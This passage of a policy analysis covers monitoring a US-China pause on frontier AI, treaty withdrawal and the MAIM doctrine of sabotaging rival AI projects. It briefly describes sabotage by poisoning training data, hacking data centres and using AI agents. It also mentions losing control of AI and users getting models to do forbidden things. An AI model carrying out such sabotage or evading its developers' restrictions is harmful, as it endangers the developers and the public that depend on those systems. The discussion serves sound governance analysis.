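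Gan also simulates a leader that slows down while the follower keeps racing, using risk figures from a worked example by AI Futures. In that example, a leader developing at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI. If a follower races as well, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent.

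Some policies reduce the leader's risk but increase the global risk. One is a risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep each month's risk below a limit. Another allows researchers to use only models from some months earlier in their work. When the leader is considered alone, its risk falls from 75 to 65 per cent under the first policy and to 68 per cent under the second. The table gives the global risk.

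| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models only | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling does badly because it slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and two countries run highly dangerous models at once. A fixed split of computing power spreads the delay over the whole period.

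The finding depends on the middle column's assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If both countries carry on to the end, the ceiling makes no difference and the rule on older models helps slightly. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. AI Futures prefers limits based on risk because they slow the most dangerous stage, but it would let the American government relax them if China accelerated. Gan's ceiling is fixed, so the simulation is more a warning about rigid limits than a test of AI Futures' proposal.

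### What it costs to deter a secret advance

In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Each can still gain by cheating. Gan's payoffs are the same for both countries and are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

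These numbers are based on the assumption that a government values sole strategic control four times as much as everything else it gets from surviving. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both governments pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

Monitoring has a strength *m*, the rate per month at which it exposes a secret advance, and costs each country 27*m*. The response window, *w*, is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If monitoring exposes the follower within the window, the leader restarts and the follower gets the 1.0 of an open race. If not, the follower gets 3.2. The chance of escaping notice for the whole window is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay as long as

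3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This gives the lower bound on monitoring, *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. The upper bound comes from what the countries will pay. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race (2.5 − 1.0), so it will refuse any agreement in which 27*m* exceeds 1.5, which means that *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months. In general terms, with *C* for the payoff from a mutual pause, *T* for an unanswered breakout, *R* for a race and η for the unit cost of monitoring, the condition is

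ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

If the two countries differ, the monitoring must deter the more tempted one and cost no more than the less willing one will pay.

When the pause begins, the window is 12 months. A 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it, because it would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. A government might not accept those odds, since a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. But even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, the chance of catching a breakout in time would be only 49 per cent.

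### Why the time runs out

Gan assumes that each country keeps adding chips during the pause to serve its customers, and that its compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheated on the first day, but has the same gap to close.

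| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Covered by the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but only with more monitoring than either country would accept. Without the extra monitoring, a restart would too often come too late, and the threat of one would no longer deter cheating. A government that tracked only the capabilities of the two countries' models would see no change, because the visible gap would be the same as on the first day.

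The date is sensitive to almost everything else in the example.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
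| The leader would get 55% of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader | Never worth starting |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In the simulation, it cuts the risk of a three-year pause by 32 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 per cent risk, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the shortest workable window to 5.44 months. Reducing the cost of monitoring works more directly, because it makes a shorter window worth guarding. At half the cost, the pause holds until month 31.8, by which point too little of the planned 36 months remains for a new cheat to overtake the leader.

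If a follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could begin if the cost were half the usual amount, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

The main example may also overstate the gap between the United States and China. It assumes the follower's research runs at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which would give China about 6 per cent of the American level. By the square-root rule, China's own research would then run at a quarter of the American pace instead of an eighth. The nearest case Gan calculates, at 27 per cent, has a last date of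 month 8.0.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the payoffs. The calibration rests on AI Futures' judgements, and AI Futures offered its 75 per cent risk only as an example. The game also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that monitoring gives away, which may account for most of monitoring's drawbacks.

Gan derives only the follower's window, but the leader might cheat too. For that case, the main example sets the follower's response time at 12 months. If this response time also shrinks as compute grows, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4, assuming that the progress made in the first 12 months at full speed is enough for a decisive lead.

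The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader pauses for all 36 months gains only a temporary lead. The follower slows down once it has nobody ahead to learn from, and the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The follower's secret advance is therefore decisive only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack.

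Iklé's question about what happens after detection is also harder to answer here. The game assumes milder dangers than the simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the game used the simulation's risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower could work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 28 per cent risk from a race, the threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

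The window may be longer than Gan's dates suggest, because Gan assumes that the cheating follower uses its whole research programme. A project small enough to hide from inspectors would be slower. With a hundredth of the chips, it would do its own research at a tenth of the speed, and the simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months, ignoring any growth in its compute. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* overwhelmingly expects a covert Chinese project to fail if verification works as planned. Gan's dates therefore apply better to a government that secretly diverts its main data centres than to one that hides a laboratory.

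### What accumulates during a pause

The AI Futures Project had already recognised that a long pause builds up unused capacity, which it calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all the accumulated chips to research at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the deal. To someone who thinks that an ordinary race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster race is hardly worse. But if the risk would have been 10 per cent, because a shortage of chips kept progress slow, the collapse of Plan A could greatly increase it.

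*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a second stockpile, of software. Under the plan, companies publish the algorithms they discover, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Gan's model doesn't include this stockpile, so its response windows are probably too long in this respect. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and software to break out would also grow.

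Limiting the number of chips would slow Gan's clock, and freezing it would stop the clock. But Plan A is meant to keep spreading the benefits of AI during the slowdown. In its scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and an economy like that would need a great many chips. The AI Futures Project instead proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could keep the accumulated chips for a race if the deal broke down. Gan's game does not include this threat, which would make cheating less attractive if each government believed the other would carry it out.

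### Leaving openly

A government that no longer wants a pause can also withdraw from it lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how treaties on weapons and the environment end. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave, and none defines when it has achieved its purpose and can lapse.

| Treaty | Notice required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
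| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| New START (2010) | Three months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |
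| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three | The United States gave notice twice |

Finke says a state must give six months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty requires three. Several of these treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In practice the leaving state decides whether this has happened, and other states may disagree. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

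For an agreement to cap the compute used in training, Finke recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke imagines that NATO and China have signed, and that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. If construction became faster, the notice period would have to be shorter. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

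Notice also protects the country that stays. If the departing government keeps to the pause until its notice expires, both can restart on the same day with the gap unchanged. The leader's restart time then does no harm, though a restart time of two months would otherwise bring Gan's last date forward by eight months. In Gan's payoffs, leaving openly yields only 1.0, the value of a race, so neither government has reason to do it while the pause is worth more than that after monitoring costs. In the main example, this holds until month 18.9.

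A government could give notice that it is leaving the pause and secretly start work before the four-month notice period ends. Two years into Gan's pause, the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up, so if it secretly started on the day it gave notice, it would be most of the way there when the period ended. Inspectors would need to work hardest during those four months, with a government that had already decided to leave. A government could also stop taking part without formally leaving, as Russia did with New START.

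A fixed end date limits how long a cheat can go unanswered. By Gan's figures, a pause of just under 12 months would end before the follower could overtake the leader, even if the leader noticed nothing. If the two countries renewed it while their compute kept growing, the second pause would have to end within about eight and a half months and the third within about six and a half. Each renewal would also reopen the negotiations. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race. He recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. Gan's dates do not apply directly to that proposal, because models could keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms, but they do apply to Plan A's five-year pause. To last until 2040, that pause would need much cheaper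 monitoring, slower growth in compute or a stronger threat than a restart.

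## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A country that discovers a rival's secret advance can restart its own work, but it can also try to disable the rival's project, or threaten in advance to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) bases a deterrence plan on this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

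### What MAIM threatens

The plan concerns a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the state succeeds, it may be able to dominate its rivals, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to disable such a project before either happens. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. If that made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

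Rivals would start with spying. They could then use insiders to tamper with training data, or hack a data centre so that its chips failed more often. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each side would explain this "escalation ladder" beforehand, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a wider war.

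| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should deter | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state dominance |
| Threatened response | Destroying the attacker's cities | Disabling the project |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project is complete |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's largest AI projects |

MAD deters by punishment, while MAIM relies mainly on denial and turns to punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore rejects the complaint that MAIM lacks MAD's assured retaliation. But a government applying MAIM acts first, so it has to predict what a project will become, while a government retaliating for a nuclear attack already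 knows what has happened.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project can work only if the side making it can see when the project crosses a known line, reach the project and do lasting damage. The rival must also believe the threat, and both sides must be able to keep the conflict from spreading.

### Seeing a project cross the line

AI progress is gradual, unlike a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a leading state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes setting the threshold for intervention at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this research would take months to produce superintelligence and would be detectable. But automation can also happen gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the researchers' work and no obvious point at which a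 rival should intervene.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that a line at full automation leaves almost no margin for error. A model trained to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research, so a rival could not wait for a project whose stated aim is AI research before acting. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor these activities more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's other benefits. MIRI minds this delay less than most governments would, because it already wants the development of superintelligence halted.

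Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm, which would let a rival win. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in this way. Spies could also mistake a new national cloud service for a race to superintelligence, which could start a war. More spying would reduce both errors, but it would also help the spying state copy its rival's methods, so the rival would try to stop the spying.

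Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections to make such errors rarer, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspectors. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let the inspectors in, but that would be much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They say a first, mild act of sabotage can make the line clear if talks fail to. They also argue that any race to superintelligence would be hard to observe, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM governments would attack on the basis of those poor observations.

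### Reaching the project and doing lasting damage

Access looks like the easiest condition to meet, because frontier training takes data centres too big to hide easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But the damage might not last, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies of the weights as they go. If they noticed tampering after two weeks, they could return to a copy from before it began and lose little more than two weeks of training.

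Attacks on hardware may also fall short. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China used covert sabotage to slow each other's AI projects but never stopped them. However, the games were few, and the players faced none of the real consequences of attacking or being attacked.

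Whether a delay is enough depends on what the saboteur wants. A country seven months behind could catch up by delaying the leader seven months, provided its own work continued. A country that wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence would have to keep attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify an agreement.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if sabotage would work. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance is worth 10, having no programme is worth 0, and sabotage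 succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Carrying on is then worth 1 on average, compared with 0 for stopping.

Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion. If the state could keep a safer programme worth 2, racing would no longer be its best option. With these numbers, the threat deters racing as long as sabotage would succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a good reply, but it requires rivals to tell a safer programme from a dangerous one, which brings back the problem with red lines.

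### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The target of a MAIM attack can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this American ambiguity in favour of vague red lines, but it also makes a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable.

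Governments currently treat training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as leaders grasp what superintelligence could do, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND authors' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. The target of the sabotage is unlikely to agree, and its view matters most for what happens next.

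There is some historical reason to doubt such threats. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, a precedent that Hendrycks and his co-authors mention, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

To contain a conflict, rivals would build data centres far from cities and use cyberattacks before missiles. This would save lives, but the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre could still retaliate by attacking something else.

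In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for a scenario where the United States leads. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI hard enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

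Raising each of these guesses by ten percentage points increases the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15. Either way, Delaney considers MAIM less likely than not, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it the default.

### Hardening, dispersing or hiding the project

A threatened state could move its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, adding more later would be even harder, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage.

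Building underground could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If a site took one year to build above ground, a buried one would take three to five, giving a rival that feared it plenty of warning and a reason to attack before it was finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

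Spreading training over many ordinary data centres could be quicker, if developers can do it efficiently. Attackers would have to hit more sites and would disrupt more businesses and public services. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of hardening projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

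All these measures weaken MAIM by making sabotage less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, if the chance of success fell from 90 to 70 per cent, racing would be worth 3, again more than the safer programme. Concealment would also make rivals more likely to overlook a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nevertheless recommends making the AI industry resilient to deter conflict. Like the MAIM proposal, it draws on the Cold War, when Schelling made a similar case for secure nuclear forces. But a secure AI project might also keep advancing, and if a rival sees the project as a bid for dominance, protecting it will look like preparation for that bid. Resilience is more likely to calm a rival worried about losing its own project than one worried about what the other side's project will produce.

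### Sabotage that looks like an accident

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this unpredictability an advantage because it helps saboteurs avoid detection.

Ordinary interruptions give a saboteur only limited cover. If they occur at random, a total of 419 would typically vary by about 20 from one period of the same length to the next, so a saboteur could cause 20 more without standing out. But all 419 took up less than a tenth of Meta's training time, so 20 more would hardly matter, and enough to ruin the run would be obvious. Corrupting the data could do more harm unnoticed, since developers might blame a disappointing model on a poor method.

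Secret sabotage can slow a project, but it gives the victim no warning to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters developers even when nobody can identify the saboteur. That makes sense if developers weigh that risk when deciding whether to proceed. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild sabotage to show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate, and for that the rival has to know who attacked and why. If AI agents carried out the sabotage, tracing it to a government would be even harder.

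A government can also suspect sabotage where there was none. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers the same confusion in military systems. If commanders cannot tell an enemy's intrusion from a fault in their own systems, they will have less confidence in any complex operation, and Fearon thinks this could mildly favour peace. In a tense AI race, however, a government whose training runs kept failing might blame its rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

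### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The attack went very well by the standards of MAIM. Israel could see and reach the target, and the damage lasted because nobody rebuilt the reactor. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not strike back.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources to conclude that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised weapons programme before the attack on the Osirak reactor. The reactor was also poorly suited to making bomb material, especially with French technicians and international inspectors on site.

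After the attack, Saddam Hussein freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route to a bomb was slower and harder, but it did not depend on a foreign reactor. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq wasted much of its effort but was still close to being able to build nuclear weapons ten years later.

Iraq's secrecy worked: when the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but United Nations inspectors later identified more than 20. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with large electromagnets, a 1940s method that Western analysts thought obsolete, so they had been watching for other technologies. Arnold fears that governments will make the same mistake with AI. Iraq's programme continued after the Israeli attack until defeat in the war and inspections ended it.

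Defenders of the attack argue that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway and that, with Osirak, he might have had one when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, which nobody can rule out. An attack also doesn't always drive a programme underground. Syria is not known to have replaced the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, though it was poorer than Iraq and fell into civil war four years later. The Iraqi evidence is strongest for the claim that the attack increased Iraq's commitment to getting a bomb, since the secret programme that followed was far larger and better organised than anything before 1981.

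The United States or China would probably recover from an attack faster than Iraq did, because it would still have its researchers, its algorithms and copies of its weights, and could buy or make more chips. It would also have a new reason to work in secret. A frontier training run is hard to hide, but a government that had just lost a data centre might accept a slower, dispersed project that its rival could not find.

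### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

How far a lagging state would go depends on what it expects to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could locate nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence effective. A lagging state might risk a great deal to avoid losing its ability to retaliate, which would leave it at the leading state's mercy.

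Kreps and colleagues include Fearon's argument against the fear of a disarming strike. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. If there were 100 targets and each attack independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived.

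The defender can also make the task harder by deploying decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory.

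Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the leader's ability to keep inventing new weapons faster than its rivals more than any single weapon. Fearon replies in effect that new weapons still require factories and trained forces, which take time to build, so a rival has time to adapt. His argument is convincing for the first years of a lead but less certain for a lead that lasts decades. He also accepts that even partial progress towards a disarming attack could set off a costly arms race.

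If Fearon is right, China could live with an American lead and would have little reason to risk nuclear war by attacking data centres. MAIM would then be less believable and also less necessary. If he is wrong, China would be desperate enough to make the threat believable, and war would be more likely. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack out of fear of an AI weapon that was never going to work.

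### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leading state could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if powerful AI made it able to. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no state would trust such an assurance. Patell and Guest agree that it would be hard to make credible, because a loss that would deter the United States from breaking its word today may matter little once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds once they have so much power.

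A country leading in AI could not prove its good intentions simply by spending money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to a peaceful leader and 120 to an aggressive one, which also expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. The aggressive leader would match any sum the peaceful one was willing to spend. A promise is more convincing if the leader would lose more than that 100 by breaking it. Damage to America's reputation might not be a large enough loss, since voters may forgive a broken promise to an adversary and a dominant state may not care what others think.

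Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control, as a kind of deposit. It would use the chips remotely and lose them if it attacked. The chips would have to be worth as much as what the United States could gain by attacking, and a dominant United States might be able to take them back by force.

Washington could instead try to make domination impossible. Developers could train models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But users already get models to do things their developers forbid. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model lacked the restriction and that later models would keep it. Patell and Guest regard the deposit and the defensive weapons as speculative and far from anything Washington would accept now.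 In the near term, they suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes.

Each of these steps would be weak on its own, but reassurance does not have to be complete. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If reassurance cut the 40 per cent to 20, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which would be enough if Beijing would attack only at 8 per cent or more. The reassurance would also only need to last until China caught up.

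In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining assurances with resilience and restraint on both sides, instead of threatening preventive war. The assurances would need to be designed carefully, because they can cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon announced new limits on AI-derived weapons, other governments might conclude that it was about to have such weapons.
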